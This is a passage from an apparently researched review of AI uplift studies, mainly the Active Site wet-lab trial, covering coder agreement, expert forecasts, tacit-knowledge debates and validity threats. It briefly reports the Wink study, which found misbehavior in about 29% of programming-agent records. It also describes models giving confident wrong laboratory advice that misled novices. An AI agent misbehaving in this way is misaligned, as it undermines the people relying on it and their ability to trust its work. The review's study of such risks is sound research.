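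Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe argued in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) that checking agreement between coders can make coding more systematic and transparent, help convince outsiders that the analysis is trustworthy, and lead a research team to discuss its assumptions. Checking can be useful even when no coder has made an error, since a disagreement may show that a category needs a better definition.

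Whether researchers need to measure agreement between coders depends on how they use the codes. Those who read a few transcripts to find out what kinds of problem occur don't need an agreement statistic such as kappa. Paskov and colleagues chose not to calculate one for their interviews with uplift researchers. But a claim that bad advice caused 55% of failures, or that it caused more failures in one arm than the other, implies that another careful coder would get a similar result. Readers need evidence of that, and an agreement statistic is one of the few ways to provide it.

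### Agreement in uplift studies

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with some of the most detailed process records in any uplift study. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, so their own accounts could not have explained the slowdown.

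METR's 95% interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduced this result from METR's data, but got an interval that just included zero when it used a method designed for small samples. The AI tools in METR's original study are also out of date. In METR's late-2025 follow-up, nine returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, although METR warned that selection may have affected this result.

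To find out how participants spent their time, METR had people label 128 screen recordings, 143 hours in total, using 27 categories of activity. The labelers had to know how to program and be familiar with Cursor, the main AI tool in the study. They marked changes of activity to within about ten seconds and could choose "unknown" when they were unsure. METR told them it would check one submission in ten and pay a $250 bonus for labels close to its own.

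That checks accuracy against METR's answers, not agreement between independent labelers. Neither the main text nor the labeling instructions report an agreement figure or the results of the checks. Some categories, such as typing a prompt, should be easy to recognize, but a still screen can mean that the programmer is thinking or has left the room. This ambiguity matters for METR's finding that programmers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they could use AI.

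The labelers could not be blind to the use of AI, since part of their job was to record it. They also needed to know what happened later, because they labeled an AI suggestion as "taken" only if the programmer didn't abandon it afterwards. This is a reasonable way to record which suggestions lasted, but it can't show whether accepting one looked sensible at the time.

The researchers analyzed 74 of the recordings, after removing those with problems such as missing footage or a large mismatch with the programmer's reported time. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. The sample may not represent all the work, however closely the labelers agreed, because they started with the shorter recordings and programmers often didn't record small changes.

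The biology studies used other protections, such as blind grading in OpenAI's study and Active Site's trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports independent adjudication. RAND's experts settled on their final scores after a discussion, so agreement between those scores would overstate how closely their independent judgments of the plans matched.

These procedures can reduce bias, but they don't measure how often two people would assign the same cause to a novice's failure. The kappas from Liu and Wang and their colleagues don't establish that rate either, because AI agents leave more complete records than someone working at a laboratory bench.

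### Language models as coders

Language models can code far more records than people can. *Wink*, a study at Meta by Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), used them to look for misbehavior in 42,920 records of programming agents at work, and found it in about 29%. The researchers required at least 80% of the records a model flagged to contain the problem, a measure called precision. If precision was exactly 80%, about 2,500 of the 12,499 flagged records were false alarms. Precision also doesn't measure how many problems the models missed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 29%.

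Nanda and colleagues also used a model to judge whether agents had recovered after receiving help. They checked "tens" of its judgments by hand and found a precision of 85.71%. If that was 30 correct out of 35, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 94%. Even when a model can code thousands of records, people may have checked its accuracy on only a few dozen.

Raw agreement with people can be misleading too. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated laboratory work, a grading model matched human coders on 85% to 88% of decision points. Agreement of 86% would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.72 if the decisions were split evenly between two categories, but only 0.22 if one category made up 90% of them.

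Models were less accurate on a task closer to diagnosing laboratory failures. *LabCompiler* (2026) tested leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on classifying errors in laboratory protocols. The best model used directly matched the reference answers about 65% of the time. A specialized system matched them 66.9% of the time, and about 78% after learning from 100 examples per category. Newer models may do better, but errors at these rates could easily change which step looks like the bottleneck.

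*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between GPT-4.1's labels and human labels, but from only 32 failures. The model was right on 19 of the 21 cases it rated as high confidence and on 7 of the other 11. If that pattern held in a larger test, people could focus on checking the cases with lower confidence ratings.

A model coder's mistakes may also differ between the arms of an uplift study. Zhang and colleagues did not show their model coders which arm each response came from, but a model might still judge model-written text in the LLM arm's responses differently from a novice's own words. It could also miss bad advice if it is prone to the same error.

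Using a second model doesn't necessarily solve this, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. A coder also isn't independent if it sees an earlier judgment. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, the model that classified failures was given the previous grader's reasoning and told to look for the underlying cause, not just repeat the numerical mismatch. That may have helped it find the cause, but agreement between the model and the grader would be weak evidence that either was right.

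## Using expert judgement to identify bottlenecks

Coders look for the cause of a failure afterwards, but researchers also need specialists to judge in advance where people are likely to fail, because they have to design the tasks and choose a sample size before anyone starts work. Active Site's trial is a rare chance to check such judgements, because its planners and 77 outside forecasters all made numerical predictions before they knew the results.

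### What experts do in a study

Experts can name the steps they expect to be hard, decide what counts as success, grade the work and forecast the results. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, an exercise in spotting emerging issues, shows one way to have experts identify bottlenecks. Participants proposed issues, scored them privately and anonymously, discussed them, and scored them again. This method produces a ranking of what the group thinks is important. Experts could rank hard steps the same way, but nobody can check that ranking until someone turns it into predictions, such as the share of novices who will pass each step.

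A badly chosen success criterion can create an apparent bottleneck. Active Site revised its criteria for three of its five tasks. In virus production, the team had given participants too little material to reach the original target, so it set a lower one to match what its own staff could achieve. The original target would have made the step look harder than it was, because some participants would have failed for lack of material.

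Active Site left little of the grading to expert opinion. Instruments measured most of the samples, and staff checked the results against fixed thresholds. In the earlier planning studies, the experts' scores were the endpoint. Forecasting is the easiest of the four jobs to check, and researchers in other fields have spent decades working out how to improve forecasts.

### How structured elicitation works

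Expert elicitation is the structured collection of specialists' judgements. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested one method on 14 questions about future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. Each person privately gave a best estimate and a range for each question. Group members then saw how their answers compared, discussed their reasons and any ambiguous wording, and privately answered again. The researchers combined the answers mathematically, so the groups didn't have to reach a consensus.

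Once the true values were known, the researchers scored the answers on accuracy (how close the best estimate was), calibration (how often the range contained the truth) and informativeness (how narrow the range was). A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but is less informative. Combined estimates almost always beat individual ones, and a second round improved both.

Arithmetic guarantees part of the benefit of averaging. If several people estimate a true value T, then

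(average estimate − T)² = average of each person's (estimate − T)² − variance of the estimates

Averaging experts' forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions but can't remove an error they all share. Suppose three experts forecast that 10%, 20% and 60% of novices will pass a step, and 15% do. Their average forecast of 30% is 15 points off, for a squared error of 225, while their own squared errors of 25, 25 and 2,025 average about 692. Two of the three did better than the group, but nobody could have known in advance which two. If only 5% of novices had passed, all three experts would have been too high, and their average would have been 25 points off.

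Asking a group is safer than relying on the most distinguished specialist. Hemming and colleagues cite research from many fields in which experience, education and reputation did not predict who would make good estimates. They distinguish knowing a subject from being able to apply that knowledge to a new situation and express it as a number. For example, a virologist may know exactly which steps trouble a graduate student and still have little idea how an untrained person with a chatbot will do. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average, although a person's confidence in a particular answer may give some indication of whether it is right.

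During discussion, experts may anchor on the first number they hear or defer to whoever speaks most forcefully, so these methods collect private estimates before and after. Even then, the estimates may converge because the experts shared good evidence or because they conformed.

Researchers can also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. In the "classical model", which the risk analyst Roger Cooke helped to develop, experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, and the researchers check these against answers they already have or will get later. An expert's 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten. An expert who misses four out of ten is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time. The method weights experts by both their statistical accuracy and how informative their ranges are, and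 it can give the weakest experts no weight. *Expert Elicitation*, a review of 33 applications of the model, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared this weighting with a plain average in 33 studies. Weighting by performance did better in all but one when they tested it on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Because that test favours the method, they also set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines accuracy and informativeness. Its ranges were about twice as informative as those from the plain average, but its statistical accuracy was about a quarter lower, so someone who mainly needs a range that contains the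 truth might reasonably prefer the plain average. An earlier test by the decision analyst Robert Clemen found an advantage in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

The practical difficulty for uplift studies is finding calibration questions. These would have to be about how well novices do unfamiliar laboratory work, and very few trials could supply the answers.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

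In August 2025, the last month of its trial, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Respondents forecast the share of participants in each arm who would succeed at all three core tasks. They also estimated the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage, and said how various trial results would change that estimate.

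The table shows the median forecasts beside the assumptions Active Site had used to choose its sample size. The last column shows the LLM figure divided by the internet figure.

| | Internet arm | LLM arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
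| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many people would finish and expected LLMs to help.

The overall forecast for unaided novices was reasonable. If the true rate had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 people in the internet arm finished. The forecasts for the LLM arm were clearly too high. Even if the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance that four or fewer of the 77 people in that arm finished.

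Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but they warn that the result is noisy. The same ordering appeared in a little over 75% of the samples they simulated from their data, and their tests found no statistically significant differences between the groups. When they ranked all participants on 12 questions with known answers, the top 15 consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If group membership were unrelated to accuracy, a top 15 without a virologist would occur about 1.5% of the time. That suggests a real difference here, but one trial isn't enough to tell whether it came from skill or from a habit of guessing low.

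Which group did best also depends on whether the forecasts are judged on completion rates or on relative effects. The virologists were furthest from the actual completion rates, mainly because they overestimated the novices. But their medians imply that LLMs would raise the rate by only a third, which is the smallest relative effect in the table and the closest to the result. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio, from 0.24 to 2.62, doesn't rule out any of the forecasts in the last column.

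Overoptimism of this kind is common. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed forecasts for 100 research projects and found that people, on average, overestimated treatment effects. Expertise in the field did not make forecasts more accurate, and higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger, and that may be enough to identify a bottleneck.

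### How the results changed views of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 people lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although they write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered theirs. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters.

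The estimates also moved closer together. Since people learned the results and saw the other forecasts at the same time, the survey can't show which caused this.

A small change seems sensible because the trial measured one contribution to the risk, in one group of people, and could have missed a modest effect. Respondents did expect to react more strongly to a clearer result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the LLM arm and only 5% of the internet arm finished, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

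*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey by the institute, found a larger response. The median expert raised their estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% if LLMs reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It is odd that experts responded more to test scores than to a fivefold effect on novices in a laboratory, which is closer to what people fear. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and the earlier one asked about several capabilities at once.

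After seeing the results, respondents expected 7% of the LLM arm to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress in predictions made in 2022. Expecting little change made forecasts more accurate for a trial that found no overall effect, but it would make them too low if newer models helped novices much more.

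### Where the planners went wrong

Parry and colleagues report forecasts for the whole sequence, not for each task. When planning the study, however, Active Site's team assumed a success rate for each core task in each arm, after consulting experts and running pilots.

| | Internet arm: assumed | Internet arm: actual | LLM arm: assumed | LLM arm: actual | Gain from LLMs: assumed | Gain from LLMs: actual |
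|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% | +5 points | +14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% | +27 points | −3 points |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% | +21 points | +6 points |

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues write that unaided novices did much better at cell culture than anticipated. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the large errors are in the other two tasks. They seem to mean that the result was surprising for a task people usually learn from a mentor.

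The planners also ranked the tasks wrongly. They expected unaided novices to find cloning the easiest of the three, but it was far harder than cell culture. They expected LLMs to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the measured gains came in the reverse order. A complete reversal of three tasks would happen by chance one time in six, and the measured gains are imprecise. Still, anyone who had used these assumptions to decide where AI would matter would have focused on cloning, the only core task where AI showed no benefit.

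The expectation was reasonable, since much of cloning is desk work that a text-based model should do well. But the planners had not accounted for how often the models would give wrong advice.

The figures for the whole sequence partly hid these errors. The planners calculated the internet arm's expected completion rate as follows:

0.585 × [0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58)] ≈ 0.188

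The expression in brackets is the chance of succeeding at both cell culture and virus production, where 0.40 is the assumed correlation between the two. Multiplying by 0.585 assumes that success at cloning is unrelated to success at the other two. In the trial, however, the same people tended to succeed at everything. Five of the nine people in the internet arm who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at cloning, compared with 14 of 76 in the arm as a whole. Because the successes were concentrated in a few people, the planners' figure for the sequence was only 2.9 times too high, although threefold overestimates on two tasks would normally compound into a much larger error.

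Even an expert list of bottlenecks that ranks the steps correctly describes only the obstacles for an average novice. A few unusually able or persistent people may get past all of them, and those people may matter most when the harm is rare and serious.

The trial is weak evidence that experts' lists are generally poor. It covers only three core tasks, and how difficult they appeared depended partly on the team's thresholds and the time limit, since some participants who failed might have succeeded with more than eight weeks. The planning assumptions also did not come from a published structured elicitation, so we can infer little from their failure about how well such an elicitation would have done. Collecting estimates privately and averaging them might have removed one person's mistake, but not optimism that everyone shared.

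Hong and colleagues suggest that larger pilot studies could produce more realistic expectations. That would help only if people believed the pilots' results. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study in which researchers told some forecasters that a pilot had found no effect. These forecasters remained too optimistic, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to the pilot's result.

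In his post for METR, Righetti considers the trial's record of what novices can do without help one of its main contributions, because experts had disagreed so strongly about this. Much of that disagreement is about tacit knowledge.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The argument that hands-on skill is a strong barrier relies largely on the history of weapons programs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, makes this argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The facilities received detailed instructions and samples, but their staff could not produce the weapons until the original scientists came to help. Production took five years at one site, partly because the process had to be adapted to local conditions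 in ways the instructions had not covered.

She infers that written information leaves out much of what its writers know. Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not be aware of it. Some belongs to teams and is lost when they break up, and some is built into how an organization works. No single person has all of it. On this view, an LLM gives a novice more written information, which was never enough to solve the problem, and the novice can't tell when it is wrong. She also objects to assessments that stop at the first stage of a program, since each later stage needs other skills and all of them have to fit together.

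The argument is strongest when applied to beginners. If trained scientists in those programs struggled despite official support and good instructions, a beginner should struggle more. But state programs tried to produce weapons on a scale that a small group might not attempt, so some of their difficulties may not apply to small groups. The history also concerns help from documents, so it is poor evidence about a system that can respond to a description of what went wrong, even if its answers are sometimes bad.

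Jia and colleagues, the SecureBio scientists who called the barrier a "myth" in October 2026, object that people use one term for very different abilities. They place these abilities on a spectrum from routine manual techniques, which they estimate a person can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, to the judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure, which takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that grouping it with routine skill makes the whole look harder to overcome than it is. They also argue that the only skills that matter for assessing risk are those a dangerous outcome requires.

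To show that basic skills are within reach, the scientists point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biology. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are less useful for judging how well someone learns alone, because most of these people had teachers, working laboratories and colleagues to ask. The scientists based their estimates of learning time on their own combined experience of about 60 years. These estimates are expert judgement without the checks of a structured elicitation, and virologists' forecasts for the trial overestimated how well novices would do.

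Active Site's results partly support both sides. The unaided novices' success at cell culture fits the claim that people can acquire some tacit skills fairly quickly. But few of them finished all three core tasks, and the study didn't require them to combine the tasks into one project, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects much of the difficulty. The models' wrong advice on cloning supports her point about people who can't evaluate what a model tells them, but the error was in explicit knowledge rather than manual skill.

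Part of the dispute is about what counts as tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts define it too narrowly, and Jia and colleagues think the term is used too broadly, but both accept that some expertise takes years to build. The substantive disagreement is about how much of that expertise an attacker would need. Harmless laboratory tasks can provide evidence on how much people learn without a teacher and whether an LLM speeds that up, but they can't settle the disagreement, because researchers choose in advance which skills the tasks require.

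Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants assessments to be based on observing people as they use AI in real experiments, including what goes wrong and how they deal with it. She is thinking of working scientists, whereas the public laboratory trials have mostly observed novices.

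## Whether findings hold for other models, people and tasks

A failure point that stopped Active Site's novices in 2025 may not stop someone with a newer model, more training or a different task. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of their interview study, describes nine problems that make uplift results hard to interpret or apply to other settings.

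The paper is based on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, out of 53 approached in July and August 2025. (It gives the participation rate as 32.08%, which would be 17 of 53.) Two researchers independently coded each transcript. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, six were mainly about biology and seven examined worst-case misuse. Fourteen interviewees worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company, so the results may miss problems that arise mainly inside companies. The interviews also can't show how much any of the problems has distorted a study's results.

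### Three kinds of validity

Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. A study has internal validity if access to the model caused the difference between its arms. It has construct validity if its tasks, measures and comparison conditions represent what the researchers mean to study. It has external validity if the result holds for other people, settings and times.

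Leakage between the arms, such as people in the internet arm secretly using a model, threatens internal validity. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. Suppose 20% of people pass a step without a model and 40% pass with one. If a quarter of the internet arm uses a model and benefits fully, that arm's pass rate rises to 25%, and the ratio between the arms falls from 2 to 1.6. The step also looks easier for unaided people than it is. Researchers may not find this use in their chat logs, because they usually log only the models they provide.

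Interviewees suggested blocking websites, monitoring the internet arm, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that participants can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data. But if participants cheated because they were stuck, excluding them would leave the more able participants in the internet arm and make the step look even easier.

Models can also change during a study. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. If everyone in the LLM arm gets an update at once, the comparison between the arms remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people get the update before others, participants in the same arm no longer all receive the same treatment.

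People usually attempt the later steps of a task in the later weeks, which further complicates the search for a bottleneck. If the model starts refusing in week ten, whatever steps people are attempting that week will look hard.

The choice of comparison is mainly a matter of construct validity. Search engines and everyday software increasingly include AI, so a comparison group with internet access but no AI works in a way that is becoming less common. Researchers can let the comparison group use an older model instead, but then they measure only what the newer model adds and miss any obstacle that both models remove. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If three successive model generations each raised the completion rate by 30% over the previous one, every study would report a modest gain, although the total increase would be about 120% (1.3³ ≈ 2.2).

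Participants in Active Site's internet arm could not ask questions on forums, so the trial can't show whether the models gave novices any help that people online could not have given.

Changes in users' skill mainly threaten external validity. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after learning about it for six months. Users can therefore learn to ask the right questions even if the model stays the same. Another interviewee wanted studies to distinguish how well people use a model now from how well they would use it after several years of practice. A trial of beginners measures only current use, but a decision to release a model may depend on what people could do with practice.

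### Newer models

Active Site calls its trial a snapshot of mid-2025 AI and recommends repeating such studies regularly. One reason to repeat them is that newer models avoid several cloning mistakes that the trial's models made, as Rodriguez and colleagues found.

A better model can also change which step looks like the bottleneck. In a hypothetical study, 100 novices depend on a model for one decision. The model gives correct advice to 50 of them, and 40% of those 50 then succeed in the laboratory. Fifty people fail because of bad advice, 30 fail in the laboratory, and 20 succeed. If a newer model gives correct advice to 90 and the same share of them succeed in the laboratory, 10 people fail because of bad advice, 54 fail in the laboratory, and 36 succeed. Laboratory failures nearly double, although nobody's practical skill has declined, because more people get far enough to fail there.

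Benchmarks are an inexpensive way to check whether a model's own abilities have changed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo drew the tasks from real experiments, with data such as gel images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article on laboratory benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

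OpenAI cautioned that the higher score doesn't mean the model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high.

The improvement is a good reason to doubt that a newer model would misread a result just because a 2025 model did, but it doesn't show how much more a novice would achieve. Forty percent of Active Site's LLM arm never uploaded an image. If the same share of people didn't upload images to a newer model, and everyone else uploaded every result and accepted the answer, a 23-point improvement in reading images would average about 14 points across the arm. The real figure could be higher if people uploaded more images as models improved,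 or lower if they doubted correct answers. Measuring it would require a study of people using the model.

Novices may also be unable to catch the errors that remain. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 161 tasks that involved interpreting images from life-science work. The models could not interpret the images accurately, while scientists with relevant expertise found the tasks straightforward. An expert might therefore quickly spot a misreading, but a novice who relies on the model because they can't read the image can't check the model's answer this way.

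AI agents in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The study gave them the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with 95% intervals of roughly 33% to 49%.

One-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge. This suggests a user who knows what to point out could get more from the same model than a novice. But the results with hints may overstate the advantage of expertise, because someone writing a hint for a benchmark can look up the answer and a scientist facing a new problem can't.

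A simulated laboratory can be a poor substitute for a real one too. DeepTech describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models proposed experiments and automated equipment carried out 4,079 of them. GPT 5.5 scored 90.74 at optimizing recipes in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. When the researchers secretly introduced errors in how the equipment dispensed liquids, the models returned to the target range in 12 of 20 runs.

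The step-by-step records helped explain some of the failures. Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept mixing data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but treated it as noise and never recovered. From the final scores alone, a reader could not have distinguished these mistakes from a failure to notice the change.

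*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another simulated test, which measured how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own with three harmless stand-in organisms. A strong result would suggest that the model can plan such work. But given GPT 5.5's results in the other test, it would be weak evidence of how the model would perform with real equipment, and even weaker evidence of how a person would perform when following the plan by hand.

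### Trained people and novices

Some biosecurity writers argue that studies of novices study the wrong people. Trained users know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices. People with partial expertise may have been using AI to get past their own obstacles long before novices can complete a difficult task with it. Past attackers also had training. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who worked on its biological program had graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that a senior government biodefense researcher mailed the 2001 anthrax letters.

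The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose the United States has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm. That gives about 300 potential attackers in the general population and 0.2 among the biologists. The biologists would then pose the greater total risk only if each potential attacker among them was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as one from the general population.

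That bar may be lower than it sounds if a novice's chance of success is tiny. A biologist with a 2% chance would be 2,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice with a chance of one in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that intent is equally common in both groups, though nobody knows whether it is, and it leaves out the large group of people with some training but no doctorate.

Both sides could be right, since novices could account for more of the total risk while trained people provide the earlier warning. But the two groups probably fail at different steps, which makes it harder to locate bottlenecks. Someone who already grows cells for a living gains little from help with cell culture, so Active Site's clearest result applies to almost none of their work. The same person may lack knowledge from a neighboring field that no novice in the trial got far enough to need.

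The published evidence on experts comes mainly from written tasks, including some in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Since OpenAI's inconclusive GPT-4 study of 2024, two Anthropic system cards have reported larger effects:

| System card | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level experts, written virology task | 1.97 times the internet-only score |
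| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 PhD-level biologists, written biological plans | 0.64 with the model, 0.37 with the internet only |

The second result, a ratio of about 1.73, was statistically significant. The tasks and scoring differed, so the results don't show that the later model helped less. The scores also don't measure the chance of success. Graders judged no plan in the Mythos Preview study fully viable, so the experts with the model improved their plans but did not remove every serious fault.

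Neither score shows where the model helped. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that model cards often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Kevin Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a threat that was new to them. Those with an LLM did slightly worse than the baseline, partly because the model's false statements misled them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the errors still show that biologists outside their own specialty can be misled much as novices can.

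No public laboratory trial appears to have tested trained biologists with and without a model. One reason may be that experts are hard to compare, since a researcher with three years' experience and a professor with twenty can both count as experts. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each person with themselves, as METR did with programmers by randomly allowing or barring AI for each task.

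Having each person do one task with the model and one without can give a much more precise estimate of the model's effect than splitting the same number of people into two arms. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.75, the estimate has an eighth of the variance, so 33 experts would be as informative as 264 split between arms. But the tasks have to be equally difficult, and someone who learns a useful approach from the model on the first task may use it on the second, making the model look less helpful than it was.

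### What the tasks leave out

Results depend heavily on the task. Models from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' answers to the computer-based problems set by Zhang and colleagues, but did not raise the number who finished Active Site's core laboratory tasks. The two studies also differed in participants and procedures, but predicting the laboratory result from the computer-based one would have been wrong.

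Even the laboratory tasks left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks together. Each omission removes opportunities to fail, so completion rates are probably higher than they would be for the whole project. Uplift for the whole project could be larger or smaller than the uplift measured. Suppose 10% of people complete the tested work with the internet and 14% with a model, and one in 20 of each group could also complete the omitted parts. The overall rates would then be 0.5% and 0.7%, so the ratio would still be 1.4, but the difference would shrink from 4 percentage points to 0.2. If the model also doubled people's chances of completing the omitted parts, the rate with the model would be 1.4% and the ratio would rise to 2.8.

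In a connected project, people use what they made at one stage in the next, so a small fault may cause trouble only later. They then have to work out which earlier step went wrong. A model might be very useful for this, or it might confidently identify the wrong step, but a trial with unconnected tasks would show neither. Any responsible study has to accept some limitation of this kind for safety.

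A study also has to choose one route to a goal that people could reach in several ways. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on others. The bottlenecks that process-level studies find are also specific to a route, so a step that limits success in the experiment may hardly matter elsewhere if people can go around it.

### Cybersecurity and chemistry

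Public process-level evidence about harmful tasks comes mostly from biology. The interviewee with the cybersecurity study worried that its simulated environments might not resemble real networks closely enough for any measured uplift to matter.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* briefly describes a cybersecurity study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta compared how many phases of each challenge people completed, a simple process measure, and found no significant uplift in either group.

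All participants worked without the model first, so practice could have improved the second set of results, while tiredness or a harder second challenge could have lowered them. Meta's analysis can't separate these effects from the model's. The model also dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what AI agents can do for an attacker now.

There is less public evidence on chemistry. Meta's planning study included chemical scenarios but tested only written plans. Paskov and colleagues name biology, software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences as fields covered by their interviewees' studies, but not chemistry. Biology results can't fill this gap, because chemistry involves different practical skills, materials and typical mistakes.

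### What reporting standards ask for

Readers can judge how widely a finding applies only if researchers report the details that limit it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which its developers wrote in consultation with 23 experts, covers the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks. Its main checklist doesn't cover human uplift studies, but an appendix gives preliminary guidance on them.

Several of its requirements would still help readers of process-level evidence. Developers should state the exact model version, which safety measures were active, and how they elicited the model's performance, so that readers can tell whether a participant's failure might reflect a refusal or an outdated model. They should also report how closely human graders agreed and whether they checked any automated grader against people or other graders. For human baselines, they should describe whom they recruited and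 how they got participants to perform well.

Under STREAM, developers should also report what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. This would be useful for claims about bottlenecks, since the same transcript can support several explanations. But STREAM scores measure only the quality of reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test could still score well.

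*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for human trials, based on five principles. Three of the principles are the kinds of validity that Paskov and colleagues used. The fourth concerns whether the statistics support the conclusion, and the fifth whether others can see and repeat what the researchers did. It recommends keeping the model version fixed and monitoring whether participants follow the rules on AI use.

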